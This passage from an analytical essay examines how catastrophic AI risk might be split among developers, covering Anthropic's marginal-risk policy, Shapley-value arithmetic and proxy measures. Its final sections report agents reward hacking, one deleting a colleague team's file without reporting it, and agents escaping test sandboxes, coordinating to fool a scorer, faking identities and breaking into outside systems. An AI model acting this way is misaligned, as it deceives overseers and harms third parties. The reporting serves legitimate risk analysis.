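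In February 2026 the company replaced the exception with a different structure and dropped the commitment to pause. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, commits the company to some safeguards whatever its rivals do. It recommends more demanding safeguards for the whole industry, which Anthropic will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world could be less safe.

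This claim is stronger than the one from 2025. In the older clause, Anthropic's share was positive but small, like A's 2.88 points in the first version of the race. The newer argument is that the share could be negative, like C's, and it depends on Anthropic being safer than the developers who would take its place. Anthropic added that the situation had not yet arisen.

Version 3.4 defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the risks from Anthropic's systems are relatively lower in view of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". The word "unavoidably" sets a baseline in which rivals' risks are fixed, although some of them may exist because Anthropic sped those rivals up, and others might disappear under an agreement. The definition also covers only arguments that Anthropic's risks are relatively lower. If an analyst compared the world with and without Anthropic and found that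 acceleration made its contribution larger than its direct risks, the policy's definition would not cover that analysis.

Extra duties apply if Anthropic determines that the absolute risk from AI systems such as its own is high across the industry, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk. Its risk report must then cover four more topics:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors, as far as it knows
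- how the comparison affected its assessment of the risk
- what benefits there are in keeping its models or advancing further
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a risk report. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, must also approve it. The extra approvals do make it harder to go ahead, but the approvers would be judging a comparison with Anthropic's rivals, and Anthropic admits elsewhere in the policy that it will often lack information about those rivals.

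Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if its marginal contribution is limited. How much that would tell the public depends on what "absolute" means. In February's risk report, Anthropic defined it as the industry-wide risk if every developer had models and practices similar to its own. For lab C this would be 99.2% × 30%, or 29.76%. A careful company could therefore correctly report an absolute risk of 29.76% and a marginal risk of −16.96 points while the aggregate risk is 69.44%. If Anthropic uses the same definition to decide when its extra duties apply, recklessness by its rivals would not trigger them.

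The ratings so far have been well below that trigger. In February, Anthropic rated its main risks as low or very low. In August, according to Axios, it raised the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. These ratings cover only existing models, including internal ones, so they do not refute Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, which includes models not yet built.

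An appendix to version 3.4 contains further commitments that depend on competitors. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could automate AI research, and clear evidence shows that no rival is close, it will delay development as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all rivals with such models can make strong arguments of that kind, Anthropic will delay until, as far as it can tell, it matches or exceeds their safety. If a single rival adopts a better safeguard that would cost Anthropic no more to implement, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up but will not necessarily delay anything.

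The first of these commitments fits the with-and-without calculation well. A lab with no rivals cannot argue that another lab would have created the risk anyway, so if A were the only lab, its share would be the full 72 points. But the appendix requires no delay in the case people worry about most, where several labs are close together and at least one is careless. Anthropic does write that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover.

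### The dispute over marginal risk

The LessWrong post that compared AI companies to careless virus laboratories estimated that one developer's marginal risk is between a tenth and a third of the total. It argued that a reduction of this size cannot make an unacceptable risk acceptable. If the chance of extinction were 10%, a tenth of it would still be one percentage point, or about 80 million expected deaths.

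In the reader's three-lab race, the total risk is 31 times the marginal risk. The author replied that the simple estimate works better when risks are small, which is true if the risks are also independent. But a standard based on marginal risk perversely becomes easier for companies to meet as the world gets closer to certain disaster, because each company then adds less risk.

The author next objected that a company can make any increase in risk look small by splitting it into smaller steps. If a company permits itself any release that adds no more than 0.1 points to the risk, ten releases can add a full point, yet each one passes because it is compared with a world that already contains the earlier releases. The author suggested that a limit on how fast risk may grow would make more sense, but had not seen anyone propose one. The AI Futures Project's plan to cap the risk from each company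 over a coming period would roughly serve as such a limit.

Another remedy is a fixed baseline, which Anthropic already uses in part of its policy. For novel biological and chemical weapons, it asks whether a model could replace expertise that would be scarce in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Later releases by any developer do not change that baseline. Marginal risk analysis has no fixed baseline, so a model could far exceed the 2023 threshold while adding little to what rivals offer. Anthropic's promise to report absolute risk is meant for this situation, but it does not commit the company to reducing that risk.

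The steps also multiply when there are many developers. In the post's example, ten companies each add 1% in a month, for a 10% increase overall. If these are independent chances of catastrophe, the exact total is 9.56% after a month and would be 70% after a year. Each company could accurately say that it was responsible for about one point a month. The numbers are invented, but the objection does not depend on them. Limiting what each company adds does not limit the total unless somebody also controls the number of companies.

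The author's broader complaint was that the reasoning works against cooperation, because developers ought to be agreeing not to build systems with unacceptable risks. One reader objected that people who defend Anthropic's existence claim that the company improves the odds, not that it adds only a little risk. The author replied that the complaint was about using marginal risk as an institutional standard, not about anyone's reasons for taking a job.

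If a company's share is negative, it reduces the danger by staying in the race, and a rule that forced out only that company would do harm. But a company whose share is small but positive still adds to the danger, and it is asking to be excused for doing so. A policy that lets companies invoke marginal risk has to distinguish between these cases. That depends on estimates of how dangerous rivals are, which each company makes for itself.

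Williams and Freund at first reacted negatively to Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, mainly because dropping the pause makes the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a credible signal that the danger was serious. They thought a report in which the company admitted to unacceptable risk while defending deployment would attract much less attention. They also feared that other companies would weaken their commitments without adopting the new reports. Some frameworks modelled on Anthropic's have already influenced regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

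Williams and Freund became more favourable to the policy after comparing it with the alternatives. Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but by its own account it would then have fallen behind and lost its ability to do safety research. It could also have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, but that would have rewarded it for arguing that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Williams and Freund preferred a company that states openly what it will not do, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. Their approval depended on how the company carries out the policy, since it still largely grades its own work, and on whether competitors copy its transparency or only its retreat from the promise.

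They argued that if no company can lower the total risk much alone, then by Anthropic's own logic it should put far more effort into rules that bind everyone, and they thought its efforts fell short of that. In June 2026 the company published proposals for regulation. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) calls for developers to test their models for four categories of risk and publish a risk report at least every six months, and acknowledges that transparency alone is not sufficient.

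## Shares by averaging over every combination of developers

In the first version of the three-lab race, where all the labs are equally dangerous, each lab adds 72 percentage points to the risk if it joins first (its stand-alone risk) and 2.88 if it joins last (its with-and-without share). Neither figure, summed over the three labs, equals the aggregate risk of 89.28%.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, is a compromise between the two. It averages what a lab adds over every order in which the labs could join. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". A lab adds 72 points if it joins first, 14.4 if it joins second and 2.88 if it joins third. The average is 29.76 points, a third of the aggregate risk.

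### Three labs in six orders

To calculate Shapley shares, you need the probability of catastrophe for each subset of the labs if those labs were the only ones. Here are those probabilities for the second version of the race, with A and B at 90% and C at 30%.

| Labs in the race | Risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| A alone, or B alone | 72% |
| C alone | 24% |
| A and B | 86.4% |
| A and C, or B and C | 57.6% |
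| A, B and C | 69.44% |

The next table shows the labs being added one at a time in each of the six possible orders. In the order A, C, B, for example, A raises the risk from zero to 72%, C lowers it to 57.6%, and B raises it to 69.44%.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 72 | 14.4 | −16.96 |
| A, C, B | 72 | 11.84 | −14.4 |
| B, A, C | 14.4 | 72 | −16.96 |
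| B, C, A | 11.84 | 72 | −14.4 |
| C, A, B | 33.6 | 11.84 | 24 |
| C, B, A | 11.84 | 33.6 | 24 |
| Average (Shapley share) | 35.95 | 35.95 | −2.45 |

Every row sums to 69.44, so the averages do too, apart from rounding.

An equivalent formula works with subsets instead of orders:

lab's share = sum, over every subset S of the other labs, of [s! × (n − s − 1)! ÷ n!] × [risk with S and the lab − risk with S alone]

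n is the number of labs, s is the number in S, and 3! means 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which the labs in S, and no others, join before the lab whose share is being calculated. For C, this fraction is 1/3 when nobody has joined, 1/6 when only A has, 1/6 when only B has, and 1/3 when both have. C's share is therefore 24/3 − 14.4/6 − 14.4/6 − 16.96/3, or −2.45 points.

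This averaging also works when with-and-without shares add up to too little or too much. If all three labs succeed or fail together, whichever joins first adds the full 72 points and the others add nothing, so each lab's share is 24 points. For the three companies with risks of 1%, 2% and 3%, whatever triggers a smaller risk always triggers the larger ones, so all three split the first point, the two riskier ones split the second, and the riskiest keeps the third. Their shares are 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83 points.

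When a 2% risk of attack depends on both one company's model and another's automated laboratory, each company gets one point instead of two. The irreplaceable chipmaker in the first version of the race no longer gets the whole total, but its 61.92 points are still by far the largest share. Each lab gets 9.12.

### The four axioms

Plenty of other averages would produce shares that sum to the total. The main argument for this one is Shapley's theorem that it is the only method of division to satisfy four axioms. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, give a compact statement of them. Applied to risk, they are:

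- Efficiency: the shares sum to the aggregate risk.
- Symmetry: if two labs add the same risk to every subset that contains neither of them, they get the same share.
- Null player: a lab that adds nothing to any subset gets a share of zero.
- Additivity: if you add two sets of risk figures together, each lab's share of the sum is the sum of its two separate shares.

With-and-without shares fail the efficiency axiom. Symmetry and the null-player axiom are hard to dispute if the shares are meant to measure only risk. They are less convincing if the shares are meant to measure blame, since two labs may add the same risk even though only one knew it was doing so.

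Additivity makes sense for expected deaths. A company's share of the deaths expected from pandemics and cyberattacks together should be its share for pandemics plus its share for cyberattacks. Additivity is less natural for probabilities, because the chance that at least one of two disasters happens is usually smaller than the sum of their chances. Basteck and Huettner consider additivity a desirable technical property with less moral appeal than the other three.

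Yet additivity is much of what distinguishes Shapley's method from other rules. Chen (2025), in *Explaining Risks*, shows that a rule called Euler's decomposition has counterparts of the other three properties when it divides the standard deviation of an investment portfolio, a common measure of the portfolio's risk. If two independent assets have standard deviations of 3 and 4, the portfolio's is 5. Shapley's method divides this into shares of 2 and 3, and Euler's into 1.8 and 3.2.

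Basteck and Huettner prove that two other conditions can replace additivity, except when there are exactly two players. Applied to risk, the first condition is that a group of labs cannot change its combined share merely by redescribing how its joint risk divides among its members. The second is that the group's combined share cannot fall when its joint risk rises and every other figure stays the same. A regulator might find these conditions easier to defend than additivity, since the labs would supply much of the data and would have reasons to skew it.

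### Four figures for lab C

The methods so far give lab C, the careful one, four different figures on the same assumptions.

| Measure | C's figure, in points | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone risk | 24 | The risk if C were the only lab |
| Outcome share | 9.92 | The chance that C's system causes the catastrophe |
| Shapley share | −2.45 | What C adds on average, over every order of joining |
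| With-and-without share | −16.96 | What C adds when A and B are already there |

C's share can be positive or negative depending on the measure, because the measures differ in how much they count C's effect of keeping more dangerous labs from finishing first. C's stand-alone risk omits this effect because C has no rivals to displace, and the outcome share omits it too. The with-and-without share counts it in full against two dangerous rivals. In the Shapley average, C joins first in a third of the orders and displaces nobody, second in another third and displaces one rival, and last in the rest and displaces two.

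C's Shapley share is so close to zero that a small revision to the chance that its system causes disaster would change the share's sign. The Shapley share becomes positive once that chance exceeds 34.6%, whereas the with-and-without share stays negative up to 81.3%. A lab whose system had a 60% chance of causing disaster would have a Shapley share of 13.65 points and a with-and-without share of −7.04 points, and could publish whichever figure it preferred.

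Negative shares are normal in finance, where some holdings gain when the rest lose. Hagan, Lesniewski and colleagues (2021), in *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value*, divided the variance of a simulated portfolio among 25 sources of risk, three of which had negative shares.

The four figures for C would agree if each absent lab were replaced by an equally capable lab with a harmless system. C would then add 9.92 points in every order, because its presence would no longer affect any other lab's chance of being first. A regulator setting safety standards needs this comparison, which measures how much risk would disappear if C became perfectly safe. The Shapley share, by contrast, does not describe the effect of any single decision, because no regulator will remove labs in a random order. It is more useful for dividing a fixed total, such as the cost of a compensation fund, although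 C's negative share would then entitle it to a payment.

### Worlds nobody has forecast

Averaging over every combination requires a risk figure for each non-empty subset of companies, or 2^n − 1 figures for n companies. That is seven for three companies, 511 for the nine that the Future of Life Institute graded, and 4,095 for the twelve whose safety frameworks researchers scored in 2025. Most of these figures would be for scenarios that no forecaster has considered, such as one where Mistral and xAI are the only companies developing AI.

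Sampling can reduce the arithmetic. Hagan and colleagues estimated the shares of 25 sources of risk, which have over 33 million subsets, from 100,000 random draws. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) describes an exact shortcut for its model of losses that spread from one party to another through a network. But both methods need a way to calculate a figure for any subset that comes up. Economists who divide risk among banks this way, and actuaries who divide it among insurance accounts, have models that do this.

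The three-lab race is such a model. It produces all seven figures from two numbers for each lab, so twelve companies would need only 24 numbers. It needs so few because it assumes that a lab is equally careful whichever other labs are in the race. Suppose instead that C, if it had no rivals, would test its system long enough to halve its chance of causing disaster to 15%. C's stand-alone risk falls from 24% to 12%, and its Shapley share falls from −2.45 to −6.45 points. A's and B's shares each rise by two points. The shares change even though the aggregate risk of the actual race stays the same, and they change because of an assumption about how C would act alone, which nobody will ever observe.

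Such worlds count for a lot in the average. When there are twelve companies, the one world in which a company has no rivals gets a twelfth of the weight in its share, as much as all 462 worlds in which it has exactly five rivals combined. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty with valuing training data in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*. The Shapley value emphasises tiny datasets, but a language model trained on one produces nothing meaningful. They warn that using zeros or random numbers for the missing values could seriously distort the results. A world with a single AI developer may be just as hard to assign a value to.

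Choosing baselines is also harder, because Shapley shares require one for every combination of missing developers, while with-and-without shares require only one per developer.

### Companies that split or merge

The Shapley value also depends on what counts as one company. If three labs, A, B and C, are equal, each is assigned a third of the risk. If A then splits into two labs, each as strong as B or C, there are four equal labs with a quarter each, and A's owners have half. The shares of B and C fall from a third to a quarter even though neither has changed what it does.

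A's share would rise even if the division didn't change the danger, though some of the increase here may seem fair because A now has two full-strength labs. Suppose instead that each half of A has about a 55% chance of success, so that together they have the same 80% chance as before. The aggregate risk is still 89.28%, but A's share rises from 29.76 to 34.16 points.

No adjustment can remove this problem while keeping exact Shapley shares for every reported company. Burnat and Davidson (2026) prove this in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* with an example about people who sell training data. Two sellers are both necessary, so each gets half the payment. If one pretends to be two sellers, both necessary, the payment is split into three equal shares and that seller collects two. More generally, when n parties are all necessary and one splits into k pieces, its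 share is multiplied by nk/(n + k − 1).

Sellers of data have a reason to split because they want large shares, but AI companies would want small shares of risk, so they would have a reason to merge. If two of three equal labs merged into one lab equal to the third, their combined share would fall from two-thirds to a half. A levy based on Shapley shares could therefore encourage concentration in the industry.

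Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to group identities that belong together before calculating anything. They can detect copied data from the data itself, but they need evidence about who owns the accounts when a seller splits a dataset into pieces with nothing in common. Ownership of companies is usually easier to establish, but partnerships and partial stakes are harder to group. For example, Manifold's market on who will reach AGI first lists OpenAI and Microsoft as a single answer, but someone else could reasonably list them separately.

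Lee and colleagues instead calculate a share for each item of data and add up the shares for the items each owner holds, so nobody's share depends on how the others are grouped. AI companies have no natural smallest unit like an item of data, and dividing them into models, data centres or employees would give different shares.

A related method, the Banzhaf value, is less sensitive to splitting because it gives equal weight to every subset rather than every order. *Replication-Robust Payoff-Allocation for Machine Learning Data Markets* (2020) lists neutrality towards the merging of two players among the Banzhaf value's defining properties. However, the shares no longer sum to the total. In the second version of the race, A and B get 32.96 points each and C gets −5.44, which leaves 8.96 of the 69.44 points unassigned.

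### Whether every order should count equally

In *Shapley Value*, Hart (2008) calls the value an "a priori evaluation" of a player's prospects. Giving every order of arrival equal weight is reasonable when you know nothing about who comes first. But you often know who came first among real companies, because some were founded earlier or built on others' research.

The equal weights come from the symmetry axiom, so anyone who doubts that the labs are interchangeable can reject that axiom and keep the rest. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, review methods that do this, including one that excludes orders that contradict a known sequence. If C entered the race after A and B, only the orders in which it joins last remain, and its share becomes −16.96 points, the same as its with-and-without share. If C came first, its share is its stand-alone risk of 24 points.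 The three shares sum to 69.44 points either way.

Another method keeps all the orders but makes some more likely than others. Lee and colleagues recommend varying one participant's weight to see whether its share is stable, and C's is not. Doubling C's weight, which makes C more likely to join late, lowers its share from −2.45 to −9.28 points, and halving the weight raises the share to 5.57 points. C's negative Shapley share is therefore weak evidence that C makes the world safer.

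There is still a case for equal weights. A company's founding date may matter for blame, but it does not change how much danger the company poses now, and rewarding late arrivals would let a new lab claim that the risk was already there. Whether to keep equal weights is a judgement about fairness that more data on the labs would not settle.

The axioms also don't specify a scale for measuring risk. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) used Shapley values to explain a statistical model's predictions. They found that the signs of these values and the most important factor could change depending on whether they expressed the output as a probability, as log-odds or as a yes-or-no decision.

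The same can happen to C. Instead of percentage points, risk can be measured by the negative logarithm of the chance of avoiding catastrophe, a scale on which independent risks add exactly. Switching to this scale changes C's share of the total from −3.5% to −27%. If C's system had a 35% chance of causing disaster, C's share would be slightly positive in percentage points but clearly negative on the logarithmic scale.

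### Applications to AI risk

Researchers have begun to use Shapley values in studies of AI risk, though neither example here divides risk among companies. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. In each model, the expected annual damage is the product of four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage if it does. They estimated each factor with and without AI assistance and used Shapley values to divide the change in damage among the four.

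When damage is the product of several factors, taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the order of the factors no longer matters. If AI doubled the number of attackers and raised their success rate by half, the damage would triple. The extra attackers would account for 63% of the change and the higher success rate for 37%. This simplification doesn't apply to the three-lab race, because labs do not multiply one another's risk.

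None of the four factors dominated across the nine models, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important. Some shares were negative, and in one espionage model all four factors fell when attackers used the AI of 2025. Part of that is probably an artefact of using language models in place of human experts for most of the estimates. The language models sometimes gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the averages. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

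Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, come closer to dividing risk among actors. They ran simulations in which AI agents worked and spent money in an economy, traded in a financial market or reacted to posts on a social network. When a simulation produced an extreme event, such as a burst of market volatility, they calculated a Shapley share for every action by every agent. They then added up the shares for each agent's actions to get that agent's share.

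To find out what would have happened without an action, the researchers replaced it with one that experts had marked as safe and reran the simulation. Calculating exact shares for four agents over five rounds requires about a million combinations of actions, but a sample of 1,000 usually gave nearly the same answer. A few agents generally accounted for much of the risk.

Tang and colleagues tested the shares by replacing the ten actions that had the highest shares. In the financial market, this cut the risk by 51% to 78%, depending on which language model ran the agents, while replacing ten random actions changed it by less than 9%. Results in the economy were less predictable. With one language model, replacing the three actions with the highest shares raised the risk by 32%, although replacing three at random raised it by 86%. A high Shapley share is an average over many combinations, so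 it does not guarantee that removing the action from the combination that actually occurred will reduce the risk.

These researchers could calculate a figure for any combination of actions by rerunning their simulation. Nobody can rerun the AI industry without Google, so the shares of real developers would have to rest on estimates of what would have happened without particular developers.

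## Shares by computing power, use, test results and incidents

A proxy share requires no guess about an industry without Google. It starts from things that people can measure now, such as how many chips a developer uses or how often its models misbehave in tests, and assumes that these track risk. The usual formula has two parts:

developer's share = (its exposure × its hazard rate) ÷ (sum of exposure × hazard rate over all developers)

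Exposure is the amount of risky activity, and the hazard rate is the expected harm per unit of activity. For drivers, these might be miles driven and accidents per mile. Each party's share is a fraction, which you multiply by the aggregate risk to get percentage points. Bank regulators score banks using similar indicators, and one proposal for AI liability uses a formula of this kind.

### An example with three labs

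Suppose three labs, A, B and C, create a total risk of 10%, and each lab's share of it is proportional to its exposure multiplied by its hazard rate. C is more careful, and its hazard rate is half that of A or B. A has the most computing power, B the most revenue and C the most users. If exposure is measured by computing power, of which A has 50%, B 30% and C 20%, the labs' weights are 50 × 2 = 100, 30 × 2 = 60 and 20 × 1 = 20. A therefore has 100/180 of the risk, or about 5.6 percentage points.

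| Exposure measure | Split between A, B and C | A's share | B's share | C's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 50 / 30 / 20 | 5.6 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Revenue | 20 / 50 / 30 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Users | 20 / 10 / 70 | 3.1 | 1.5 | 5.4 |

Each lab has the largest share of the risk on one measure. C has more than half the risk when shares are based on the number of users, even though it is the safest lab per unit.

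The formula divides a total risk but does not estimate it. If every lab became twice as safe, the fractions would stay the same. If A alone became twice as dangerous while forecasters left the aggregate at 10%, B's share by computing power would fall from 3.3 to 2.1 points, although B had changed nothing. Proxy shares approximate outcome shares at best, partly because they cannot be negative and so leave out any benefit from a careful lab that keeps a careless one from finishing first.

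### Computing power

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the best figures by company. It estimates how much computing power five American developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip.

| Developer | Thousands of H100 equivalents | 90% interval | Fraction of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 | 28% |
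| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 | 26% |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 | 19% |
| Meta | 996 | 606–1,638 | 16% |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 615 | 551–700 | 10% |

Computing power is plausibly linked to catastrophe, because a developer with more of it can train more capable systems and is more likely to build a decisive one first. But these totals also include chips used to serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between research and serving customers, while Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training. If Anthropic's share for research and training was above 73%, and both companies' splits were the same at the end of the year, Anthropic had more research computing power than OpenAI.

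Training compute, the computing power used to produce a particular model, is a narrower measure still. The EU's AI Act uses it to set a threshold for stricter duties. It leaves out much of what developers do. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

The estimates are shaky. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about three-quarters as much data-centre capacity as OpenAI. Reported spending on cloud computing suggests a wider gap, with Anthropic spending $6.8 billion in 2025 and OpenAI $16.3 billion. Epoch AI gives Anthropic's figure a wider margin of error, but a share based on what a rival told its investors is still easy to dispute.

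If the risk were divided by who owns the chips, OpenAI and Anthropic would have almost no share, because they rent nearly all of their computing power. Most of the risk would instead fall to the companies that rent it to them. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

These shares also assume that risk is proportional to computing power. Risk may grow faster than that if the largest developer is much more likely to be first. If it grows with the square of computing power, OpenAI's share of the five-company total rises from 28% to 36%, and xAI's falls from 10% to under 5%. The figures also omit Chinese developers and are a year old, which matters because computing power can change quickly; OpenAI's quadrupled in 2025.

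### Revenue, users and internal use

Revenue figures are more recent than the computing power estimates, and they put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI, reversing the order of the two largest independent labs. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion from July to September 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. OpenAI had 59% of the two companies' combined computing power in the December estimates but 37% of their combined revenue in the third quarter.

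A year earlier, OpenAI would have had about 73% of the revenue, since 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) puts its growth over the year at 2.6 times. Its share has halved in twelve months because a competitor is selling well, so revenue share is a poor measure of how dangerous a company is. Anthropic's revenue in 2023 was $41 million (Forlini, *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand*, 2026), but it published a policy on catastrophic risks that year.

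The two companies also count revenue differently. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud, Anthropic books the whole payment as revenue. According to Epoch AI's documentation, OpenAI has received no share of what Microsoft earns from hosting its models since the two renegotiated in April 2026. The same amount of use through a cloud provider can therefore add the full payment to Anthropic's revenue and nothing to OpenAI's. Price cuts also distort revenue as a measure of use. Anthropic said that lower prices and discounts took about $600 million off its revenue growth between the second and third quarters, while use of its models rose.

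OpenAI has around one billion users, far more than most rivals, and more than 100 million of them pay. The number of users would be a sensible measure of exposure for harms that happen one conversation at a time, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. It is much less suitable for loss of control, because someone who asks for a recipe counts as much as a business that leaves hundreds of agents running overnight.

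None of these measures captures internal use well. A lab that kept its strongest system to itself would have no revenue or users from it, yet that system might be the most dangerous anywhere. The Future of Life Institute's survey asks companies about internal deployment, and the institute recommended that OpenAI assess the risks before broad internal use rather than afterwards. To measure exposure properly, a regulator would need to know how many agents each company runs internally, for how long, and what they can access.

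### Cheating in tests

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its test results. One of the tracker's benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an agent passes the check on its work by cheating. The score is the percentage of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario, in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

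Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 4.1% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated in 4.1% of runs, but the interval for that figure is 1.2% to 7.8%.

Each rate is for a single model, and a developer has many models. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A single rate for Google would have to weight each model by how much people use it.

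Gray Swan classifies cheating under loss of control, one of its four catastrophic risks. There is some evidence that the two are connected. Faisal cites research that Anthropic published in August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. But the research doesn't show how much cheating raises the risk of a catastrophe. Grok 4.7 cheated 64 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra, which doesn't make it 64 times as likely to end civilisation. A catastrophe also requires capability, and a model that cheats constantly may be too weak to do much damage.

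The ratio also depends on the hazard. Gemini 4 Neon cheated ten times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with chemical weapons, a single attempt succeeded four times as often with Neon as with Astra (5.7% against 1.4%). For biological weapons, it succeeded about twice as often (6.2% against 2.9%). But Google's newest models were among the best at resisting attacks hidden in material that an agent reads.

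Measured cheating rates also depend on the instructions and on how thorough the audit is. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. Without a warning, 37% of apparent successes involved cheating, whereas an earlier audit by the US standards agency NIST found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a similar exercise. The strictest warning reduced the models' tendency to cheat from 33% to 8.5%, although warnings made four models cheat more.

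An agent's behavior also depends on the agents it works with. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with about 20,000 agents, in which agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. If that held for every developer's agents, a 64-fold difference between models working alone could almost disappear when they worked in teams.

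### Grades for safety practice

The Future of Life Institute's index measures what companies do about safety, which is less directly related to harm than how their models behave. Seven reviewers each chose their own weights for the evidence, and the institute averaged their grades. Only four of the 37 indicators concern existential safety, while ten concern information sharing.

That makes the index partly a measure of openness. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, and all four got an overall D- or F. A secretive company may well be more dangerous, but the index cannot distinguish poor practice from good practice that outsiders don't know about. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models, whose customers add their own safety controls. Axios also noted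 that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several reviewers share its concerns. This might make all the grades harsher, which would matter little for shares unless it also changed the ratios between companies.

One invented way to turn the index into a hazard rate is to subtract each company's overall score from 4.3, the value of an A+. Anthropic's score of 2.66 gives a hazard rate of 1.64, and xAI's 0.65 gives 3.65. For four of the companies, the next table multiplies these rates, and separately the Gray Swan rates, by computing power. Google has two Gray Swan rates, one for Gemini 4 Neon and one for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

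| Company | Computing power alone | × cheating rate (Neon for Google) | × cheating rate (Flash for Google) | × index shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 34% | 3% | 1% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind | 31% | 25% | 73% | 32% |
| Anthropic | 23% | 10% | 4% | 17% |
| xAI | 12% | 62% | 23% | 20% |

OpenAI's share of the risk ranges from 1% to 34%, depending on the column. The cheating rates largely determine the shares in their columns because they differ so much between companies. The index barely changes the split by computing power because its highest hazard is only 2.2 times its lowest. The middle columns also combine units that don't match. A rate per run should be paired with the number of runs, and the number of chips is a crude substitute for that.

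The index and the tracker agree that OpenAI and Anthropic are better than xAI. Their agreement is modest evidence about the order of the companies and very little evidence about the size of the gaps between them.

### Break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026, several companies' models went beyond cheating and entered real computer systems. In the best-documented case, which began with a cybersecurity benchmark in July, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment that should have had no internet connection and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the benchmark's automatic scorer.

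OpenAI disclosed two more escapes in August, on the same day that the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an agent had faked identities to plant malware (Constantin, 2026, *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*). *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) described four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Meta confirmed a case involving one of its models (CNN, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and The Indian Express (2026) reported one involving Google's Gemini in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*.

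These incidents resemble a catastrophe more closely than benchmark results do, because they involved real systems and a failure that people fear from more capable AI, a model acting outside the boundaries its developers had set. Anthropic judged that its models had recklessly discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. Any estimate of how often such behaviour would lead to mass deaths is still a guess.

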